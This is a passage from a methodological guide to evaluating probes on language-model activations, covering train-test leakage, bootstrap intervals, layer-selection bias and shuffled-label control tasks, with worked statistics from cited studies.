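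The difference was largest for clinical notes, the style with the lowest scores. Their average AUC was 0.704 on all facts and 0.631 on held-out facts, a drop of 0.073, compared with 0.027 for each of the other two styles. Some of this drop could be because the 100 held-out facts are harder than the rest, but overlap between the training and test facts is also a plausible explanation. Every question appears with both a right and a wrong answer, so recognising the question alone would not help, but the probe could have learned something about particular combinations of question and answer.

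### Several answers to one question

The largest effects come from studies of a related task, predicting whether a model's own answer is correct. Sharma, Sayem and Ibrahim (2026), in *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-Rank Multilinear Decomposition*, had two models write ten answers to each question and trained detectors on the activations. If 75% of the answers go into training at random, a question stays on one side only when all ten of its answers do. The chance that it ends up on both sides is

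1 − 0.75¹⁰ − 0.25¹⁰ ≈ 0.944

In the two datasets where they counted the overlap, between 92.6% and 95.7% of the questions appeared on both sides of the split. They compared this split with one that keeps all answers to a question on the same side. The table gives AUCs for two detectors on answers by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. HARP is an earlier method that uses a small neural network. LOTUS, their own method, compresses activations from nine layers and classifies them with a random forest (a large set of decision trees).

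| Dataset | HARP, split by question | HARP, split by answer | LOTUS, split by question | LOTUS, split by answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ-Open | 0.677 | 0.810 | 0.793 | 0.911 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.775 | 0.852 | 0.878 | 0.940 |
| TriviaQA | 0.888 | 0.925 | 0.917 | 0.941 |
| TyDiQA-GP | 0.799 | 0.918 | 0.879 | 0.947 |

Splitting by answer raised AUC for every detector tested on both models, by amounts ranging from less than 1 point to 13.3 points on a 100-point scale. None of these detectors is a linear probe, so the numbers may not apply to truth directions. The leak is hard to spot in a published paper because the training and test sets are almost the same size under both splits. HARP's released code splits by answer.

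Even when the data are split by question, a detector can get a good AUC by recognising hard questions, without distinguishing right from wrong answers to the same question. Sharma and colleagues therefore report a within-question AUC, which compares only answers to the same question. For HARP on TruthfulQA with Qwen, it was 0.678, compared with an ordinary AUC of 0.775. On TyDiQA-GP, it was 0.827, slightly higher than the ordinary AUC. For a dataset with one true and one false version of each fact, the equivalent is the share of facts whose true version scores higher than the false one.

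### New facts about familiar people

Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *When the Wrong Key Wins*, measured how well detectors of wrong answers work on new questions about people who already appear in the training data. They used ScientistQA, which asks a model which of two scientists fits a description and has several questions about the same person. They compared a split that keeps all questions about a person together with one that assigns questions at random.

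On questions for which Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has learned the relevant facts, the AUC of one activation probe rose from 0.730 to 0.904 when the same person could appear in both the training and test data. The accompanying table gives the lower figure as 0.765, so the rise is either 17 or 14 points. A second detector deletes influential words from the question and measures how the model's preference between the two candidates changes. Its AUC rose by only 0.6 points on these questions and 2.5 points on the full dataset. The table also lists rises of 2 to 5 points for this detector on two other models, although the researchers write that they completed the comparison only for Llama.

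The first probe could have learned which people the model tends to get wrong. The second relies more on how the model reacts to the deletions, which may be why overlap helped it less. But Tong and colleagues point out that they also changed the test procedure, from five-fold cross-validation to single held-out sets, so overlap may not explain all of the rise.

This leak can occur only if the entity predicts the label. If each city appears equally often in true and false statements, its name alone doesn't help predict the label. Counting the true and false statements for each entity is a quick check before choosing a split.

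### When overlap makes little difference

Overlap between training and test data does not always inflate a score. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) studied probes that detect rule violations, and 68% of its test cases came from a rule that also appeared in training. Removing those cases barely changed the AUC (0.962 versus 0.956). But in foundational rights, one of the 19 domains where both scores could be computed, the AUC fell from 0.909 to 0.731.

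Only 31 of the 200 test cases in that domain remained after the removal. By a standard approximation, an AUC of 0.731 on 18 violations and 13 compliant cases has a standard error of about 0.09, so chance could explain much of the drop. Domains with the most overlap have the least data left to measure its effect once it is removed. Planning the split before collecting statements is better than filtering the test set afterwards.

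In *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking Without Retrieval*, Vazhentsev, Marina and colleagues (2026) used the strictest of the five levels. They built factual claims from PopQA, a set of questions about entities of varying popularity, and split them so that the training and test sets shared no entities or question templates. They also kept the mix of popular and obscure entities similar in both sets. Otherwise, the test set could have been harder simply because the model knew less about its entities. They did not test a looser split for comparison, so their results do not show how much familiar templates would have helped.

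Whatever the level of the split, the researcher has to estimate everything from the training data alone, including the average subtracted from each activation and any rescaling. The researcher also needs to merge exact duplicates before the split, as Sharma and colleagues did with repeated TriviaQA questions.

### Confidence intervals from facts

The fact-level bootstrap estimates how much the AUC would vary with a different choice of test facts. With 100 test facts, the researcher draws 100 facts from them at random with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all, and includes all versions of each drawn fact. The researcher computes the AUC for this sample, repeats the process 1,000 times, and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

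Mishra and colleagues used this procedure. On the held-out textbook statements, the AUC was 0.802 for Llama-3-8B (interval 0.74 to 0.86) and 0.733 for Gemma-2-2B (interval 0.67 to 0.79). The intervals overlap, but one model may still be better than the other. Since both were tested on the same facts, a better way to compare them is to compute the difference between their AUCs in every resample and check whether the interval for that difference includes zero. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) use intervals for the difference to compare probes with text-only classifiers, and they resample whole maths problems instead of individual attempts.

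Resampling individual rows can make the result look far more certain than it is. If a test set has ten wordings of each fact and all ten get the same score, the extra wordings add no information. A row-level bootstrap still counts them as ten times as much data, so its interval is too narrow by a factor of √10, or about 3.2.

When each fact has just one true and one false version, treating the two as independent can make the interval too narrow or too wide, depending on the probe. Mishra and colleagues say it makes the interval too narrow. This is correct if the probe scores the true version especially high and the false version especially low for facts the model knows well. But if some topics get higher scores whether the statement is true or false, the two versions' scores rise and fall together, and the interval is too wide.

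Resampling people instead of rows makes little difference when few people contribute more than one example. One of Yen's comparisons had 67 positive examples from 63 people, and the interval was 0.866 to 0.939 when resampling people and 0.863 to 0.940 when resampling rows.

The bootstrap also leaves the probe unchanged, so it does not measure how the result would vary with different training facts. To measure that, the researcher has to repeat the split and refit the probe. Over five random splits, the AUC of LOTUS for Qwen had a standard deviation of 0.1 points on TriviaQA but 5.2 points on NQ-Open, where Qwen could answer far fewer of the questions correctly, so the training set was small.

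### A third split for tuning

Picking the layer with the best test score can inflate that score. Suppose 16 layers all have a true AUC of 0.75, and each measured AUC has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.03, which is about right for 100 facts. The best of the 16 will score about 0.80 on average. In practice, neighbouring layers have similar errors, so the real inflation is smaller but not zero.

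The remedy is to divide the facts into three groups. With 500 facts, a researcher could fit the probes on 300, use 100 to choose the layer, penalty and threshold, and test the chosen probe once on the last 100. All versions of a fact still have to stay in the same group. When Vazhentsev and colleagues combined probes from several layers, they similarly fitted the probes on one part of their training data and the weight given to each layer on the other. If there are too few facts for three groups, a researcher can use nested cross-validation, which repeats the choice of layer, penalty and threshold inside each training fold.

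Mishra and colleagues had no third group and chose layers on the 100 held-out facts. They note that the choice was not very sensitive, since a median of 8 layers had intervals that overlapped with that of the best layer. Even so, the measured loss between styles depended on how they chose:

| Rule for choosing the layer | Average loss of AUC |
|---|---|
| Best layer for each style separately | 0.095 |
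| One layer with the best average over all four styles | 0.080 |
| One layer with the best textbook score | 0.160 |

The last rule is closest to what someone with only textbook statements could do when building the probe, and it gives a loss twice as large as the second rule does. It probably overstates the loss, because the chosen layer is the one with the highest textbook score on these particular facts, which favours the textbook style over the others. Choosing the layer on a separate group of facts would remove this bias and still show how a probe tuned on textbook prose performs on other styles.

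## What a shuffled-label control measures

Researchers need a baseline for a probe's score on new facts, such as the score of the same probe refitted to shuffled labels. The meaning of the shuffled-label score depends on how they assign the random labels and on what the training and test sets share.

### A linear probe can fit random labels

A linear probe with d inputs and a bias can fit any labelling of up to d + 1 points, provided the points are in general position. In two dimensions, a straight line can separate any three points that do not lie on one line, whatever their labels. This is not always possible with four points, because no straight line can separate one pair of opposite corners of a square from the other pair.

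Counting equations shows why. Write the labels as +1 and −1 and require that

w·xᵢ + b = yᵢ

for every statement i. Each statement adds one equation, and the unknowns are the d weights and b. With at most d + 1 points in general position, these equations always have a solution. For 800 statements with activations of 4,096 numbers, there are 800 equations and 4,097 unknowns, so a perfect probe exists for every one of the 2⁸⁰⁰ possible labellings. The training AUC can be 1.0 whether the labels come from an atlas or from coin tosses, so it is no evidence of a truth direction.

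A linear probe with d inputs cannot fit every labelling of more than d + 1 points, but it can still fit half the labellings of 2(d + 1) points. For a probe with 4,096 inputs, 2(d + 1) is 8,194 statements, about seven times as many as Poulis and colleagues used to train their probes on cities.

Real activations are not always in general position. At layer 0, for example, every full stop has the same activation, so no probe can separate them. *RAPTOR* (2026) tested how often a linear classifier could fit its training set without error. With real labels, it did so in 26 of 28 layers on city statements and in 152 of 168 cases across six datasets. Some of that success may reflect real information about the labels, a difficulty with any training score.

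### Hewitt and Liang's control tasks

The method comes from research on grammar. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) asked whether a probe's high accuracy reflects what a model's activations encode or what the probe has learned by itself. Their main test was part-of-speech tagging, in which a probe uses activations from ELMo, a 2018 language model, to assign each word in a sentence one of 45 tags, such as singular noun or past-tense verb.

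The control task assigns each distinct word one random tag, drawn so that every tag is about as common as in the real data. If "run" gets the tag for adjectives, it counts as an adjective in every training and test sentence. Grammar doesn't help predict these tags, so the probe has to recognise each word from its activation and memorise its tag. It can do this only for words that occur in the training data. The highest possible control accuracy is therefore the share of test words that also occur in training, plus chance accuracy on the rest.

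Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as the accuracy on real tags minus the accuracy on random tags. All figures in the table are percentages or differences between them.

| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Network with one hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| The same network with far fewer hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

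The full-size network scores 0.1 points higher than the linear probe on real tags and 21.6 points higher on random ones. Its tiny advantage on real tags may therefore come from a greater capacity to memorise. Shrinking the hidden layer removed much of that capacity and barely reduced accuracy on real tags. The most popular way to restrain probes was dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, but it did not reliably help.

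Selectivity also changed the comparison between layers. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to identify the word, which is a strong clue to its part of speech. They also tested an untrained network on top of ELMo's basic word vectors. On accuracy alone, it seemed almost as good as the second layer (96.3%), but the linear probe's selectivity there was only 20.6.

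### One random label per row or per fact

Many later papers use the term "control task" for a plain shuffle, in which every row gets its own random label. Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021), in *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, trained a probe on the representations of two country names to predict whether the countries share a border. For the control, they permuted the labels of the country pairs ten times. Accuracy was between 0.81 and 0.87 with real labels and between 0.49 and 0.52 with permuted ones. The probe was a network with 100 hidden units, and the same countries can appear in many pairs, so it had the capacity and the opportunity to memorise. But memorising could not help it predict the permuted labels of other pairs, because the random label of France and Spain has no bearing on the random label of France and Italy.

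The meaning of "selectivity" has also changed between papers. *Type and Complexity Signals in Multilingual Question Representations* (2025) cites Hewitt and Liang for its shuffled labels but divides the difference in accuracy by the control accuracy. By that formula, the linear probe's selectivity in the table would be 0.37 instead of 26 points. Comparing selectivities requires checking both the formula and how the researchers assigned the random labels.

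For truth probes, a row-wise shuffle gives each statement its own random label. The counterpart of Hewitt and Liang's control task is a fact-wise labelling, which uses one coin toss per fact. If the dataset has only one version of each fact, true or false, all wordings of that version get the same random label. If it has both versions, the toss determines which one is labelled "true", and each wording gets the label of its version.

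The two procedures give different results when wordings of the same fact appear in both the training and test sets. In the earlier example, the training statements were "Oslo is in Norway", at (3, 0, 0, 1), and "Lima is in Chad", at (0, 3, 0, −1). Suppose the coin tosses label the Oslo statement false and the Lima statement true. The difference-of-means direction is then (−3, 3, 0, −2), and the test statement "Oslo is a Norwegian city" scores −11, so the probe classifies it as false. Under fact-wise labelling, this matches the test statement's random label, because both Oslo wordings have the same label. Under a row-wise shuffle, the test statement gets its own coin toss, so the probe matches its label half the time.

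Suppose a larger dataset has 200 facts, each stated in one version but two wordings, and a researcher randomly picks 320 of the 400 statements for training. About 64 of the 80 test statements then have their other wording in the training set. Under a fact-wise labelling, a probe that memorises perfectly gets those 64 right and half of the other 16, for an accuracy of 72/80, or 0.90.

The AUC can be even higher than the accuracy. If a share s of test statements use facts that also appear in training, and the probe gives its most extreme scores to these memorised facts, it ranks a pair of statements at chance only when neither fact appeared in training. The accuracy is then s + (1 − s)/2 and the AUC is 1 − (1 − s)²/2.

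| Share of test statements with another wording in training | Fact-wise accuracy | Fact-wise AUC | Row-wise AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 50% | 0.75 | 0.875 | 0.50 |
| 80% | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

The fact-wise figures are upper limits, since a real probe memorises imperfectly. The row-wise AUC averages 0.50 no matter how badly the split leaks, so a researcher who shuffles rows could report a chance-level control and miss the leak.

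When the split separates a fact's true version from its false version, a fact-wise control can instead score below 0.5, because the two versions always have opposite random labels. Yen's probe fell below chance for a similar reason, since the near-copies in that data had opposite real labels. A row-wise shuffle would average 0.5 here too.

### What to expect on held-out facts

If no fact appears on both sides of the split, the expected control AUC is 0.5 for either procedure. The coin tosses for the test facts are independent of the probe's training data. For any scores the probe gives the test statements, each set of tosses is as likely as its exact opposite, and reversing the tosses turns an AUC of 0.6 into 0.4, so the average over all possible tosses is 0.5. This holds for every layer and any probe, including a large network that could memorise the whole training set.

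On such a split, selectivity is the real AUC minus 0.5, apart from noise, so it adds no information to the AUC. With other measures, the subtraction can mislead. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, trained probes to predict the frequency of words and short word sequences, with different sequences in the training and test sets. They scored the probes by R², which is 0 for a probe that always predicts the average and negative for one that does worse. The control probes could not predict labels for unseen sequences, and their R² was always negative, so subtracting it made selectivity higher than the real score.

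The same experiments included grammar tasks in which the training and test sets could share words. For two of these tasks, selectivity was negative at every stage of the model's training. Wang and colleagues explain that a probe can easily identify a word from the activations and so look up its random label, while the real labels depended more on the rest of the sentence. Negative selectivity therefore does not show that the activations lack the property being tested.

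On held-out facts, the main use of the control is to show how far an AUC strays from 0.5 by luck. If the test set has n₁ statements labelled true and n₀ labelled false, and the labels are random and independent, the standard deviation of the AUC is

√[(n₁ + n₀ + 1) / (12 n₁n₀)]

With random labels, the AUC has a standard deviation of 0.041 for 100 examples of each class and 0.13 for ten of each. *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* (2026), a study of models for brain recordings, reports an AUC of 0.670 for a probe distinguishing patients with two kinds of dementia. When the participants' labels were shuffled 100 times, the AUC averaged 0.517, with a standard deviation of 0.106. The real score was only about 1.4 standard deviations above the shuffled average.

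That study shuffled labels by participant. For truth probes, labels need to be shuffled by fact, so that all wordings of a fact get the same label, even when the split has no leak. As with the bootstrap, counting rows instead of facts makes chance variation look too small. Suppose a test set contains ten true and ten false facts in ten wordings each, and all wordings of a fact get similar scores. Shuffling by row gives an AUC standard deviation of about 0.04, so an AUC of 0.65 appears to be nearly four standard deviations above chance. Shuffling by fact gives about 0.13, which puts the same AUC only slightly more than one standard deviation above chance.

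The researcher also has to refit the probe after every shuffle. *Excess Separability* (2026), which uses probes to detect whether a model saw a benchmark during training, tested this on simulated data with no signal. Resampling the test items around a fixed probe gave false alarms in 3.0% to 8.7% of runs, because it did not account for how much the fitted probe varies. Refitting the probe to shuffled labels kept the rate between 2.0% and 2.5%. When the baseline was fitted on half as many items as the probe under test, false alarms rose from 6.7% to 21.7%, so a control probe should train on as many statements as the real one.

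If the average control AUC over many shuffles is clearly different from 0.5, something is wrong with the procedure. One possible cause is that the test labels influence a choice, such as which layer to report or which end of the direction to call "true". With 100 test statements of each kind, always choosing the end that gives the higher AUC would raise the average to about 0.53. Another possible cause is that some test statements are also in the training set with the same labels.

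A control can also show that a measure is too easy. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) tested whether non-linear probes could recover an object's colour, and counted an answer as correct if the right colour was among the probe's ten highest-ranked options. For one Llama model, the score was 0.824 with real labels and 0.882 with control labels. The control equalled or beat the real score in all six models tested, so the raw scores alone would have produced six false positives. Because the task had only about eight colours, a probe could score well by ranking colours above all other options, regardless of the object.

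### Objections to the control

Hewitt and Liang wrote that only the probe can learn a control task. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) dispute this in *Probing via Prompting* because they found that control accuracy also depends on the activations. They compared two ordinary probes with a prompting method, which places trained vectors before the text so that GPT-2 itself outputs the part of speech. They then repeated the control task on a copy of GPT-2 with randomly reset parameters.

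| Method | Real tags, trained GPT-2 | Random tags, trained GPT-2 | Random tags, reset GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.3% | 74.5% | 7.7% |
| Network with hidden layers | 94.0% | 69.6% | 45.7% |
| Logistic regression | 89.6% | 48.8% | 35.8% |

Resetting the model lowered control accuracy for every method, so control accuracy does not depend only on the probe. Prompting seems to learn the task by itself the least, since on the reset model it reached only 13.1% on the real tags, against 47.9% for the network and 38.8% for logistic regression. Yet prompting has the lowest selectivity on the trained model, which would suggest that it is the method most prone to learning the task by itself.

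The objection is correct that selectivity depends on the activations as well as the probe. To memorise a word's tag, a probe first has to recognise the word, and some activations make this easier than others. Hewitt and Liang relied on the same point when they compared ELMo's layers. Because of this dependence, it is risky to use selectivity to rank probing methods as different as prompting and logistic regression. The objection hardly applies to truth probes tested on held-out facts, because no activation can help a probe predict a random label for a fact it has not seen. If the split has a leak, however, the result of a fact-wise control may well differ between layers, depending on how easily the probe can recognise a fact in each.

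Gressmann, Király and colleagues (2019), in *Probabilistic supervised learning*, raise a different objection, that a model trained on shuffled labels is not an uninformed predictor, meaning one that ignores its input and gives the same answer every time. Its predictions can still depend on the test inputs and may be right. In their example, a feature is 1 in two thirds of cases and −1 in the rest, and the true label always equals the feature. An algorithm pairs the most common feature value with the most common label. Shuffling does not change which values are most common, so the algorithm finds the correct rule even in shuffled data.

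They chose the algorithm to make a theoretical point, but a linear probe can fail in the same way if it has no bias term and the researcher does not centre the activations. In the example, the feature and the label both average 1/3. After shuffling, their product averages about 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9, and a least-squares fit without a bias gives the feature a weight of about 1/9. Any positive weight ranks the cases perfectly, so a probe trained on shuffled labels would get an AUC of 1.0 on the real test labels.

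Balancing the labels prevents this, because labels of +1 and −1 then average 0. Subtracting the average activation before fitting also prevents it. Scoring the control against shuffled test labels also brings its expected AUC back to 0.5. If the problem goes unnoticed, it makes the test more conservative, since, as Gressmann and colleagues point out, a baseline that scores too well makes researchers miss real effects rather than report false ones.

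An uninformed predictor gives every statement the same score, so every true-false pair is a tie. AUC counts each tie as half, so the predictor's AUC is exactly 0.5. The control's average AUC on held-out facts is therefore known in advance, and a researcher runs the control to measure the spread and check the procedure.

### What the control cannot detect

The control cannot distinguish truth from anything that correlates with it in the data. On Marks and Tegmark's city statements, a probe that detects only text probability would do well with the real labels and average 0.5 with shuffled ones, as would a probe that detects truth. The early-layer directions of Poulis and colleagues, which reverse on negated statements, would also pass the control.

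The same limit applies to leaks that involve the real labels. *bioLeak* (2026), a software package for finding leaks in biomedical data, compares a model's score with its scores on permuted labels. In simulations with a genuine signal and no leak, the difference was significant in all 50 runs, so a significant difference in data with a leak could not be attributed to the leak. In simulations without a signal, the test could detect leaks, but its sensitivity depended on the kind of leak and how the data was split. It was less sensitive to differences between batches of samples when each test set came from a single batch.

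A researcher who suspects that a probe relies on a particular feature instead of truth can shuffle the labels only among statements with the same value of that feature. Suppose half the statements name countries whose statements are 70% true, and the other half name countries whose statements are 30% true. A full shuffle removes this pattern and gives an average AUC of 0.5. Shuffling within each country preserves it. If the test set names the same countries as the training set, a probe that uses only the country can then reach an AUC of 0.70, so a probe for truth would have to score higher than that.

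*Refit the Probe* (2026) used a shuffle of this kind on models that process sequences of symbols. It swapped whole series of labels between sequences, so each label stayed at its original position. On a task with nested brackets, the control probes had an accuracy of about 0.242, which is what position alone allows. The real probes reached 1.000, so position could not explain their accuracy.

A restricted shuffle controls for only the features the researcher chooses to preserve. To measure how well the wording as a whole predicts the labels, a researcher needs a classifier trained on the text itself. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) applied such a baseline to four well-known probing studies, including one on truth, and found that the text largely explained some of their claims, while others held up.

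## Running the shuffled-label test and reading the result

On held-out facts, probes trained on shuffled labels have an average AUC of 0.5. Some score higher by chance, and the test measures how often they reach the real probe's score.

### The procedure

The researcher first fits and tunes the real probe and scores it on the held-out facts. The rest of the test has six steps:

1. Shuffle the training labels, giving all wordings of the same statement the same label.
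2. Refit the probe with the same tuning. If cross-validation chose the penalty for the real probe, let it choose the penalty again.
3. Choose the layer by the same rule. If the real score is the best of 16 layers, keep the best of 16 here too.
4. Score the refitted probe on the same held-out facts.
5. Repeat steps 1 to 4, for example 1,000 times.
6. Compute p = (1 + number of shuffled scores at least as high as the real score) / (1 + number of shuffles).

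If 3 of 1,000 shuffles score at least as high as the real probe, p is 4/1,001, or about 0.004. We add 1 to both numbers because the real labelling is counted along with the shuffled ones. If the labels have nothing to do with the activations, the real score is equally likely to have any rank among the 1,001 scores, so a p of 0.05 or less comes up at most 5% of the time.

Some researchers leave out the 1s. Hackett, Thudumu and colleagues (2026) do so in *Pretraining Objective Matters in Extreme Low-Data FGVC*, a study of image models that grade emeralds. Their formula gives p = 0 whenever no shuffle reaches the real score, which no finite number of shuffles can justify. With the 1s, the smallest possible p from 200 shuffles is 1/201, or about 0.005. *Unread or Unenforced?* (2026), which probes content filters, advises reading a p at this minimum as "no null draw reached the observed value"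 and not as an estimate of 0.005.

Step 4 doesn't specify whether the held-out facts keep their real labels. *MVPANI*, a toolkit for brain-imaging data, shuffles only the training labels, which can hide a strong signal. Suppose each activation were a single number, positive for true statements and negative for false ones. A probe trained on shuffled labels would give this number a positive or negative weight by chance, so its AUC on the real test labels would be either 1 or 0. About half of the shuffles would match the real probe's perfect score, and p would be about 0.5. If the researcher shuffles the test labels as well, the same probes have AUCs close to 0.5 and p is small. The problem is milder when activations have thousands of dimensions, but shuffling both sets avoids it.

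Shuffling only the test labels takes less compute because the probe is not refitted. This works if the test facts were not used to fit the probe or choose the layer. It does not work with cross-validation, where each statement's label helps to fit the probes that score the other statements. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026), which looks for signs of correct answers in a model's activations, keeps the scores fixed while shuffling the labels and has no separate data for choosing the layer, so it makes no claims of statistical significance.

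### Why one shuffle is not enough

With 100 true and 100 false test statements, shuffled AUCs have a standard deviation of 0.041, so 95% of them fall between about 0.42 and 0.58. A score of 0.57 from a single shuffle is therefore not evidence of a leak, and a score of 0.50 doesn't show how high other shuffles could score. Selectivity (the real score minus the control score) also varies with the shuffle. If the real AUC is 0.60, selectivity based on a single shuffle can easily be anywhere from 0.02 to 0.18.

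Error in a subtracted baseline can determine whether a result is significant. *Excess Separability* subtracts a baseline estimated from other data from its measure of contamination. Across repeated estimates with different random splits, that baseline varied 1.30 to 1.56 times as much as the shuffled scores. The paper's only significant result had p = 0.0075 when the baseline was treated as exact, and p = 0.0745 when its error was included.

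The number of shuffles also sets the smallest possible p. *Learning to Read Out* (2026), a study of how models develop during training, used 20 shuffles for each comparison. The smallest possible p was therefore 1/21, or 0.048, so a result is significant at the 5% level only if the real score is higher than all 20 shuffled scores. The standard error of an estimated p near 0.05 falls from about 0.022 with 100 shuffles to about 0.007 with 1,000, which is precise enough for most purposes.

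The full procedure is most important for small test sets. Hackett and colleagues had 37 images in three grades and shuffled the labels 1,000 times. With logistic regression, one image model had an AUC of 0.625, above the chance level of 0.5, but the p-value was 0.079. When they replaced the activations with random numbers, logistic regression scored 0.474, but a more flexible classifier built from decision trees scored 0.689.

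### The chance spread and the best layer

With n₁ true and n₀ false statements, the chance spread is √[(n₁ + n₀ + 1) / (12 n₁n₀)]. This formula assumes that the score is fixed and not chosen from several, that there are no ties, and that the test labels are assigned at random. Every assignment with the same numbers of true and false labels must be equally likely, so the test set can't contain repeated facts or true-false pairs. In *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, Hai and Li (2026) call the formula exact for a held-out sample. Their scores come from cross-validation, so they also ran their whole procedure on data with no signal and measured how often it gave a false alarm.

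Choosing the best layer violates the last assumption. The table shows the effect if each layer's chance score varies independently, with 100 true and 100 false test statements.

| Independent layers | Average best AUC by chance | Best AUC exceeded by 5% of shuffles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.567 |
| 4 | 0.542 | 0.591 |
| 16 | 0.572 | 0.612 |
| 32 | 0.585 | 0.621 |

With 16 layers, a researcher should therefore expect an AUC of 0.57 even when there is no signal to find. If the researcher chooses the layer using separate facts, the first row applies regardless of the number of layers.

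In their study of medical answers, Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto read activations at every second layer, or 16 layers in a 32-layer model, and had 100 correct and 100 incorrect test texts in each writing style. Their paper emphasises the shuffled probes' average AUC over all layers, which was 0.488. But it reports real probes at their best layer, so the shuffled probes should also be compared at their best layer. Their AUC there averages 0.557 across the 16 combinations of model and style, with a maximum of 0.622.

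A score of 0.622 does not indicate a fault. With 16 independent layers, at least one would score that high or higher about 2% of the time, and across 16 combinations of model and style, the chance of this happening at least once would be about 30%. But weaker results are much harder to distinguish from a control score this high. The table compares the scores on clinical notes, the hardest style, assuming both columns come from the same held-out facts.

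| Model | Real labels, best layer | Shuffled labels, best layer | Margin over 0.5 | Margin over shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.608 | 0.546 | 0.108 | 0.062 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.614 | 0.561 | 0.114 | 0.053 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.623 | 0.592 | 0.123 | 0.031 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.681 | 0.612 | 0.181 | 0.069 |

On textbook prose, the probes score 0.22 to 0.27 above the shuffled score, so the result there is not in doubt. On clinical notes, the margin is at most 0.07. The bootstrap interval for Gemma-2-2B on notes, 0.55 to 0.66, excludes 0.5 but does not account for choosing the best layer. The description of the shuffled test omits the number of shuffles and the p-values, so it is not enough to establish whether the smaller models' probes detect any signal in clinical notes.

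### Correlated layers and paired statements

Neighbouring layers have similar activations, so their chance scores rise and fall together. In the medical study, the researchers probed 14 of the Qwen model's 28 layers. With shuffled labels, the best layer scored only 0.497 on the patients' style. If the layers were independent, all 14 would score below 0.5 only about once in 16,000 tries.

The table of independent layers therefore usually overstates the inflation, by an amount that can't be known in advance. The remedy is to use the same shuffled labels at every layer, take the best score, and repeat with a new shuffle. The best scores then reflect the correlation between layers. Brain-imaging researchers use the same method for choices other than the layer. *Widespread aberrant functional connectivity throughout the whole brain in obstructive sleep apnea* tried ten classifier settings in each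 of 10,000 shuffles and kept the best of the ten each time.

Vicidomini applied this to the label-free truth axis, using 45 pairs of common facts and 29 layers. Across 200 shuffles, the best layer's AUC averaged 0.588 and exceeded 0.664 in 5% of them. With this many statements, the best of 29 independent layers would average about 0.62, and the best of eight would average roughly 0.588. The real axis scored 0.938, far above every shuffle. On a mixture of 250 pairs from CounterFact and TruthfulQA, an AUC of 0.638 also beat all 200 shuffles, because chance scores vary less in a larger dataset.

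Correlation between layers also affects claims about where in the network a signal first appears. A common rule is to report the layer that starts the first run of three in which the probe beats its shuffled threshold. Rahimimovassagh, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *One Mistake, Three Layers*, tested this rule on a protein model with 48 blocks. With a 5% threshold, fewer than 1% of shuffles would produce such a run if the layers were independent, but 12% to 17% did. Requiring five layers in a row lowered the rate to between 4% and 7%. In a simulation with strongly correlated layers and a weak signal that began at stage 20, the three-layer rule gave stage 1 as the start.

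Pairs of true and false statements change the chance spread of a single layer too. If each test fact has one true and one false version, a shuffle can only swap the two labels. Rank all the test statements by score, and let dᵢ be the difference in rank between the two versions of fact i. For n facts, the standard deviation of the AUC over all possible swaps is

√(Σ dᵢ²) / (2n²)

If the two versions' scores are unrelated, this gives about the same standard deviation as the usual formula, 0.041 for 100 facts. But the two versions often score high or low together because the probe also responds to their topic. If the correlation between their ranks is 0.75, the standard deviation falls to about 0.020, and an AUC of 0.56 is then three standard deviations above chance instead of one and a half. If the versions tend to have opposite scores, the standard deviation is larger than the usual formula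 gives, by a factor of up to √2.

### Different nulls give different margins

A null is the set of scores that a researcher treats as chance. Yen shows how much the interpretation of a result depends on the null. It tests the probe for conflicts between a passage and the model's memory, without retraining, on claims that a model had extracted from biographies containing an altered year. The model had restored the original year in 108 claims and copied the altered one in 62. At the last layer, the probe separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.98.

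If the scores stay fixed and the 170 labels are shuffled, 95% of AUCs fall between about 0.41 and 0.59. But when Yen kept the real labels and replaced the probe with random directions, the range was 0.09 to 0.91. The two groups of claims apparently differ in so many ways that almost any direction separates them to some extent, though either group may score higher. The table shows at how many of the 21 layers the real probe scored above each null's range.

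| Null | Layers |
|---|---|
| 30 probes trained on shuffled labels | 4 |
| 1,000 random directions | 1 |
| 2,000 random directions, corrected for testing 21 layers | 1 |
| 2,000 random directions that vary as the claims' activations do, corrected | 0 |

Shuffling the labels while keeping the scores fixed tests whether the scores are related to the labels, and here they clearly are. Comparing the probe's direction with random directions tests whether it is better than an arbitrary one. A claim that a truth direction transfers to new data needs both comparisons, especially if the new true statements differ from the false ones in length, source or wording.

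Testing layers separately with Yen's correction requires at least 420 shuffles for a corrected p below 0.05 to be possible. With 100 shuffles, the smallest possible p is about 0.01. Multiplying it by 21 gives 0.21, so no layer could be significant, whatever its score. Comparing the best real layer's score with the best layer's score in each shuffle needs no such correction.

### Restricted shuffles

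Shuffling labels only among statements that share a property, such as topic, gives a null distribution that includes whatever score a probe could get from that property alone.

Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, used this method on chains of thought, the reasoning steps a model writes before answering. They copied single activations from a chain into a run where the model had to answer immediately. If the model answered correctly, they labelled the activation "recovering", and otherwise "failed". A linear probe then predicted these labels on new questions in 25 tasks.

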